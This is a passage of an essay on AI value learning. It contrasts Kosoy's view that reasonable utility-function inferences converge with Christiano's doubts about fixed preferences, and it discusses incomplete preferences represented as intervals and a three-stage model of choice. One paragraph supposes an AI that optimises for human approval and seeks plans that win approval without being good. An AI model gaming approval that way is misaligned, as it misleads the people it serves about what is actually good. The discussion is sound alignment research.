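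Kosoy holds the opposite view and expects reasonable definitions of a person's utility function to agree closely enough that an AI could safely maximise any of them. She compares value inference with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses generated by shorter programs. Its predictions depend on the programming language, but all reasonable languages lead to similar predictions.

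Christiano doubted that even he had fixed preferences. He listed simple ways in which people could lack them: people may consist of interacting processes with different goals, their preferences may change with time or with the options on offer, and how their views about their own preferences develop may depend on the order in which they reflect. He expected the truth to be messier than any of these.

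Builders could test Kosoy's expectation by using several reasonable methods to fit the same people's behaviour and comparing the results. The early signs are mixed, because every method would show that the woman values her friends, but two standard scores gave different answers about whether a man who made 300 simple choices prefers tea or coffee.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on philosophy and psychology to make the related argument that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, so behaviour doesn't gradually reveal a stored preference. For example, a person who wants to be helpful has to judge what someone else is trying to do and whether a given action would assist. A utility function fitted only to the final choice misses that reasoning, and so may generalise to new cases in ways the person wouldn't endorse.

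Sometimes a person's reasons don't determine which of two options to prefer. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without regarding them as equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would decide the question, but an extra $100 a year in the second country probably wouldn't.

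Intervals can represent this but a utility function can't, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose the democracy is worth between 3 and 8 to her and the secure country between 4 and 7, and that she prefers one option only when its whole interval lies above the other's. The extra $100 might raise the second interval to between 4.2 and 7.2, which still overlaps the first. A utility function that used the midpoints would have started with a tie at 5.5, and the extra money would make the secure country rank higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations.

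It proposes a model of choice with three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. An AI that learned all three stages could tell whether she has a preference or has yet to form one, and in the second case it could leave the decision to her. This is better than filling the gap with a number nobody chose, but it works only if the decision can wait and she is in a position to make it. If the AI has to act before she can answer, its action will settle the question one way or the other.

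### If the process is good enough, is the fit still needed?

If an AI could predict what a person would conclude after proper reflection, it seems that it could act on that prediction without a utility function, as Christiano argued. It could predict how good the person would judge each action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, without first inferring what the person values about the outcomes, because the predicted judgment already takes the consequences into account. The AI needs no error model to separate values from mistakes, and researchers can test its short-term predictions against what people actually do. Another participant in the same discussion noted that there is no such test for an inferred utility function, so its designers would have to solve much of cognitive science at the first attempt.

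Kosoy answered that plans are good or bad because of their consequences, regardless of who approves them. An AI that optimises for approval will look for any plan that wins it, including plans that win it without being good. Longer reflection makes people harder to fool, but it also makes their judgment harder to predict, and nobody can consult a thousand-year deliberation for everyday decisions. A function that stores what the person cares about lets the AI compare millions of plans with little computation and identify differences between them that it should ask the person about.

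Christiano seems right that considered judgment defines the goal. If the woman has had enough time and information, and her judgment about the lottery tickets conflicts with the best-fit function, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the function. But an AI can rarely obtain that judgment, so for most decisions it will have to use an estimate. A fitted function can serve as the estimate if the builder scores it by how well it predicts what she would endorse. Her past behaviour is then only part of the evidence, and a function that matched all 200 choices could still be a bad fit.
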